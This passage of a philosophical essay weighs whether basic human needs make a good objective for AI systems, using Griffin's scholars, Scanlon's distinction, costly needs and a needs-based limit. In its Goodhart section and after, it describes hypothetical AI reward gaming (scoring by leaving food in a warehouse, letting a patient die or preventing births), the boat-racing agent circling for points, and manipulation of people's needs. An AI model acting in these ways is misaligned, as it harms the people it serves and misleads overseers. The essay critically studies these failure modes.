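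The definition of need doesn't cover any of this. We can use it to determine that both people are short of food, and by how much, but the result would be the same if we had decided to help neither.

### The scholars' library

In an example from James Griffin, a group of scholars can have either a library extension or exercise equipment, and they prefer the library. If their health falls even slightly below the threshold, a system that minimises shortfalls in a list of basic needs will buy the equipment, because books don't reduce any of those shortfalls. Griffin concludes that the people whose wellbeing is at issue should weigh their own needs against the other things they care about.

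One answer is that scholars who are merely unfit don't face serious harm, so their shortfall is zero and the objective gives no reason to buy the equipment. This probably deals with Griffin's case, but not with a version in which five of the scholars are heading for heart attacks and would still choose the library. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports another common reply, that people can help to decide what they need. But if the scholars insist that they need the library more, the designers must either let the list of needs follow their preferences or overrule them after consulting them. Adding autonomy to the list doesn't avoid this choice, because the weight given to autonomy then determines whether the scholars' preference prevails.

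T. M. Scanlon made a more helpful distinction in 1975. He imagined a man who would give up a decent diet to build a monument to his god, and argued that this willingness doesn't make the man's claim on others for help with the monument as strong as his claim for help with food. In the scholars' case, if the money is theirs, an assistant that bought exercise bikes against their wishes would be treating them like children. If the money is public and a nearby clinic has run out of antibiotics, their love of books gives them only a weak claim to it. Needs seem better suited to settling what people can claim from each other than to deciding how anyone should live. A system that manages a person's own budget should therefore have a different objective from one that divides a public budget.

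### Very costly needs

The shortfall objective avoids the "black hole" problem that putting needs first seems to create, in which a few very expensive patients absorb the whole budget. It does so by comparing what money can do in different places. With 2 million to spend, a system might reduce one patient's shortfall by 0.5 with a new drug, or reduce the shortfalls of 4,000 people by 0.1 each with clean water. The system would fund the clean water, which is worth 400 on the objective's scale, and spend nothing on the patient.

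Costly needs cause another problem for the objective. There will always be patients whom more money could help a little, and medical research keeps finding new ways to spend it. The total therefore never reaches zero, and a system that was supposed to stop when everyone had enough would never stop.

Designers could tell the system to ignore any shortfall that costs too much to reduce, but they would have to set the limit. For health care, the philosopher Ronald Dworkin proposed providing the level of insurance that most people would buy if they did not know what illnesses they would have. This puts hypothetical purchases into the specification. The definition of need still doesn't depend on demand, since a patient with a rare disease needs the drug that treats it whatever insurance people would have bought. But someone who has defined needs without mentioning demand may want to use demand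 to decide how much others should pay to meet them.

### Gaming the measures

According to Goodhart's law, a measure tends to stop tracking what it was meant to track once people or machines optimise for it. Großmann cites a 2023 experiment in which researchers optimised a model against a learned reward. As the optimisation went on, the results first improved and then got worse when judged by a better standard of quality. An objective based on needs is vulnerable too, because a system can act only on data about hunger. If the measure is food delivered, the system can score well while the food sits in a warehouse. If the measure is the number of people below the threshold, a system with 600 kilocalories to distribute scores best by giving 50 each to twelve people who are short by that amount, and none to a woman who is short by 600.

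A worse problem is whom to include in the sum. If it covers only living people, a man with a shortfall of 0.5 stops adding to the total when he dies, so the system improves its score by letting him die. The designers can fix this by counting a death as a full shortfall for every year the man would otherwise have lived. But a system could also prevent future shortfalls by preventing births, so the designers would also need a rule about future people. An objective that rewarded good lives would not have this flaw, though it would have others.

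The shortfall objective does not reward a system for creating needs. Gabriel describes an AI agent that learned to play a boat-racing game by circling endlessly to collect points, and never finished the race. An objective that gave credit for every need met would encourage the same behaviour, because a system could earn credit by making people dependent on something and then supplying it. Under the shortfall objective, creating a need and then meeting it leaves the total unchanged, although the company that sells the supplies would still profit.

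Human and Watkins worry about more direct manipulation. A system that knew what people need could offer to meet a need only if they did something else, or persuade them that they need something different. Human and Watkins compare the danger to lawmakers profiting from the laws they write. Letting one organisation define needs, measure them and sell the satisfiers would be a bad idea even if its definition were excellent.

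### Needs as the whole objective or as a limit

Most of what people ask of AI systems has nothing to do with basic needs. Anthropic describes the vast majority of Claude's interactions as everyday tasks such as coding, writing and analysis. A system whose only objective was to reduce shortfalls would value this work only where it helped feed or heal someone. It would rank Stigler's flour and cabbage equally with a good dinner, and would choose the cheaper one if money was tight. It would cancel every concert in a city to reduce one person's shortfall by one kilocalorie, because its objective gives no weight to music above the threshold. Someone who cares about needs can reject these implications, because needs are only the things people should not have to go without, and people value much else besides.

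The alternative is to use needs as a limit on a system that otherwise follows instructions. It would choose whichever action best carries out its instructions, provided that no one's shortfall in any need ends up larger than if it had done nothing. Gabriel mentions a similar possibility, in which AI is designed to respect people's objective interests or basic rights, which limit what it may do. With this limit, the scholars get their library and the concerts go ahead. The designers still have to provide a list of needs, with thresholds and measures, but they can often do without weights and a rule for dividing food, because the system may not trade one person's shortfall against another's. They need the weights and the rule only in emergencies where every option, including doing nothing, leaves somebody worse off.

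This limit permits neglect, because a system that found the woman short of 500 kilocalories and left her that way would not violate it. We could strengthen the limit by requiring the system to meet any need within its reach before doing anything else, but with millions of hungry people within reach, the system would never carry out its instructions.

A strict limit would also forbid almost everything, since even a delivery van's trip carries some chance, perhaps 1 in 10 million, of seriously injuring a pedestrian. So the designers must state how much risk is acceptable, as they did for the grain stores. They must also decide whether the limit applies to risks people knowingly take with their own lives. If it does, a system might refuse to help a hunger striker write to the newspapers. It seems better to let competent adults waive the limit for themselves, though it can be hard to tell from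 a conversation whether someone is competent or desperate.

The hardest cases are those in which no single action causes the harm. Each household in the village might have an assistant that orders groceries wherever they are cheapest. The first 150 to switch to the supermarket would leave nobody hungry, and only the 151st would force the village shop to close. If we blame only that one, the others have all respected the limit while helping to cause the harm. Großmann makes the general point that systems that each behave well can still cause harm together. To prevent this, somebody has to keep track of the shop as well as the orders, which is a job more for a council or regulator than for a shopping assistant.

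How far needs should guide a system therefore depends on what the system is for. Human and Watkins contrast an AI in a hospital with one that manages vending machines, and the view of Zhi-Xuan and colleagues that norms should suit a system's role supports the same conclusion. An agency that hands out emergency food exists to reduce shortfalls, and it could reasonably give a system that objective once it had decided how to divide scarce food. A general assistant works for people who mostly have enough to eat and want help with something else. A limit that protects other people's needs, together with some concern for the user's own, suits that assistant better than an objective of meeting needs alone.
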